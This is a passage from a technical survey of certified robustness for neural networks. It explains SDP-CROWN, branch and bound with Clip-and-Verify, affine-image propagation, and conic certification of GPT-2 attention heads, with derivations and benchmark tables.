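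A solver that fails to converge may still have found useful multipliers. If no matrix is strictly feasible, however, there may be no best multipliers, and a solver can keep increasing them while the bound slowly improves. Ueda and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for first-order methods than for interior-point methods, though they didn't test any first-order methods.

### SDP-CROWN adds one number per layer

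The fastest verifiers use linear bound propagation, which has no matrix of products. It starts from the margin as a function of the last hidden layer, $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ lists the total inputs of the units. It bounds this function from above by a linear function $g^\top z+h$, substitutes $z=Wx+b$, and repeats these steps for the layer before, with $W^\top g$ as the new $c$. When it reaches the input, the dual norm gives the maximum of the resulting linear function over the inputs the attacker can choose. CROWN is the best-known version, and α-CROWN also tunes the slopes $g$ by gradient steps.

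These methods choose the linear function one neuron at a time, so it has to hold on a whole box of total inputs. That suits box attacks, but a Euclidean attack confines $z$ to a much smaller set that excludes the distant corners of the box.

*SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes and recomputes the offset $h$ for the ball. The paper states the result as a lower bound on the correct class's lead. As an upper bound on the damage, it says that for a ball with centre $\hat z$ and radius $\rho$, any slopes $g$ and any $\lambda>0$,

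$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;g^\top z+\frac12\Big[\lambda\big(\rho^2-\|\hat z\|_2^2\big)+\frac1\lambda\sum_i\varphi_i^2\Big],\qquad \varphi_i=\max\{c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\;g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\;0\}.$$

The paper derives this from the dual of an SDP with a 3 by 3 matrix for each unit, but we can also check it directly. Inside the ball, $\tfrac\lambda2(\rho^2-\|z-\hat z\|_2^2)$ is nonnegative, so adding it to $c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-g^\top z$ never lowers the value. The result is a sum of separate functions of each $z_i$, each with one parabola for positive $z_i$ and another for negative $z_i$. Maximising each function and adding the maxima gives the formula.

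As in the trust-region problem, $\lambda$ is the multiplier on a squared-length constraint. Only this constraint couples the units, so each layer needs just one multiplier. The full SDP has on the order of $n^2$ variables for a layer of $n$ units. Every positive $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so an optimizer can tune $\lambda$ and the slopes together with gradient steps and stop at any time.

Suppose $n$ units all have output weight 1, and $z$ lies in the ball of radius 1 around zero. The usual upper line for each unit is $\tfrac12z_i+\tfrac12$, so the offsets add up to $n/2$. The new bound, with the same slopes, has $\varphi_i=\tfrac12$ for every unit, and the best multiplier, $\lambda=\sqrt n/2$, gives a total offset of $\sqrt n/2$. In both cases, the linear part adds at most $\sqrt n/2$. For 10,000 units, the per-neuron bound is 5,050 and the new bound is 100, which is the true maximum.

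For a ball around zero, the per-neuron offset is $\rho$ times the 1-norm of a vector, and the new offset is $\rho$ times the 2-norm of the same vector. The new offset is therefore smaller by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$, and the two are equal if only one unit matters. (One passage of the paper mistakenly has "at least" instead of "at most".) There is no such formula for other centres, but the new offsets were also tighter in the experiments.

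The method needs a ball for every layer. It gets these by multiplying the radius by the spectral norm of each weight matrix, so it shares a weakness with the product-of-norms bound. For the experiments, Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. The table gives the share of 200 images certified and the average time per image.

| Network and Euclidean budget | Limit from PGD | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of norms |
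|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% (9 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% |

ConvLarge has six convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN certifies far more images on it than α-CROWN or β-CROWN, which adds case splits to α-CROWN. But because of the network's special training, multiplying the layers' norms already certifies 47.5% of the images in about a second, and SDP-CROWN certifies 16 percentage points more. The perturbation budget is also small, equal to the length of a perturbation that changes one colour value by 8 levels out of 255.

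On the small fully connected network, SDP-CROWN certifies far fewer images than the low-rank SDP of Chiu and Zhang. The low-rank SDP certified 53% of the images, almost all of those on which PGD attacks failed, but took about 18 minutes per image.

### Branch and bound

The strongest verifiers combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. They pick a ReLU that could be either active or inactive, bound each case separately, and split again wherever the bound is still too loose. This method is exact given unlimited time, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

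*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of cases by using the condition that defines each case to shrink the input box. Suppose there are two inputs, both between $-1$ and $1$, and a case requires $x_1+x_2\le-1$. Since $x_2\ge-1$, $x_1$ can't be positive, and neither can $x_2$ by the same argument. Only a quarter of the box remains, and the program can re-evaluate the stored linear bounds of all hidden units on it. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, re-evaluating the bounds can take 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing them.

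A slower version keeps the exact region instead of a box and tunes one multiplier per condition. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card, while a commercial LP solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. Clipping removed up to 96% of the cases on some benchmarks.

Clip-and-Verify is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition compares scalability and speed, and that the organisers run every tool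 themselves on standard hardware.

Ueda and colleagues observe that leading verifiers rarely use SDPs. This makes sense for box attacks, because the linear bounds are nearly the best possible for each neuron alone and scale to millions of neurons. For Euclidean attacks, however, even branch and bound often fails, as the table above shows.

### Affine-image propagation

SDP-CROWN performs much worse on networks without small Lipschitz constants. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the shape of the sets SDP-CROWN propagates. A weight matrix turns a ball into a usually tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN then encloses in an axis-aligned one.

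For example, let $x$ lie in the unit ball and let $z_1=x_1+0.1x_2$ and $z_2=x_1-0.1x_2$. The possible values of $z$ form an ellipse along the diagonal, ten times as long as it is wide. SDP-CROWN replaces it with a disk of radius $\sqrt2$. The output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ can't exceed 0.2, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ by at most 0.2. But the disk contains the point $(1,0)$, where the output is 1. Limiting each $z_i$ to its own interval doesn't exclude this point.

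The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid as the image $\{Wx+b\}$ of the previous layer's ellipsoid. Instead of one price per layer, it uses a price $\lambda_i$ for each unit. The bound then contains the largest eigenvalue of

$$M=D\,W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W\,D ,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the previous ellipsoid's half-lengths. Computing this eigenvalue at every step would be too expensive. Chiu and colleagues replace it by the largest weighted row sum,

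$$\max_i\sum_j\frac{l_j}{l_i}\,|M_{ij}| ,$$

which is never smaller than the eigenvalue, whatever positive weights $l_i$ one chooses. With the best weights, it equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values $|M_{ij}|$. So it loses nothing when flipping the signs of some coordinates makes all entries of $M$ non-negative, as in the exact box problems of an earlier section. In a convolutional layer $M$ is also sparse, because two inputs interact only if some convolution window contains both.

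The method also tunes the slopes $g$ freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues tested it with and without branch and bound. Methods that used branch and bound had a limit of 150 seconds per image. BICCOS, a competing method, adds further linear constraints to branch and bound.

| Network and Euclidean budget | Limit from PGD | Affine image with branch and bound | Affine image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
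|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 70.5% (14 s) | 66.5% (8 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 6% (140 s) |
| MNIST, CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% (7 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 33% (8 s) | 3.5% (147 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% (40 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 25% (104 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% (49 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 9% (8 s) | 13.5% (123 s) |

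In the last three rows, the product of norms certifies nothing, while the affine image alone does much better than the competing methods. On the MNIST network, branch and bound leaves only 2% of the images undecided. The times are comparable only within the table, since SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds on ConvLarge in 2025 and 39 seconds here.

ConvLarge is the largest network with such certificates, but they depend on training it to have a small Lipschitz constant. The networks trained without that constraint are versions of CNN-small and CNN-A.

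### Attention heads

Language models are far larger, and certificates of this kind cover only single parts of them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, certifies individual attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads each. An attention head combines information from several tokens, the pieces of text that the model represents as vectors. For a query token $z_i$, the head gives each token $z_j$ it attends to (a key) the score $s_j=z_i^\top Mz_j$. It turns the scores into positive weights

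$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_ke^{s_k}}$$

and outputs $\sum_ja_jNz_j$, where $M$ and $N$ are fixed matrices. The attacker moves each token's vector within a ball or a box to increase some linear function of this output.

Ataei proves that the problem is hard because of the scores, not the exponentials. If the query is fixed, the scores are linear in the keys, and one can compute the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query also varies, the scores contain products of two unknown vectors, and the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens.

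The relaxation lifts these products to a positive semidefinite matrix and treats the exponential separately. With $t_j=\log a_j$, the condition $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ is convex, and solvers can handle it exactly. The reverse condition, $a_j\le e^{t_j}$, isn't convex, so Ataei replaces the curve with its chord over the range of $t_j$. If this range has width $w$ and the weight is at most $a$, the chord lies at most $aw^2/8$ above the curve. For $a=0.5$ and $w=0.2$, this bound is 0.0025.

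Halving the attacker's budget roughly halves $w$, so the error falls to about a quarter. The change in the output only halves, so the bound becomes relatively more accurate as the budget shrinks, while simple interval bounds overestimate the change by the same fraction at every budget. Ataei computes the final bound from multipliers, with an explicit allowance for rounding errors, so an inaccurate solver can't invalidate it.

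On every attention head of GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It bounds one head's direct contribution, for example to the difference between two words' scores, when the normalised vectors entering that head are perturbed. It does not account for how later blocks respond to the change.

Chaining certificates through all 12 blocks would bring back some of the looseness. Ataei shows that methods that bound one operation at a time add up separate maxima, even when no single input can attain them all. If one operation contributes $u^2$ and the next contributes $-u^2$, with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, the separate maxima are 1 and 0, so the bound is 1, although the contributions always cancel.
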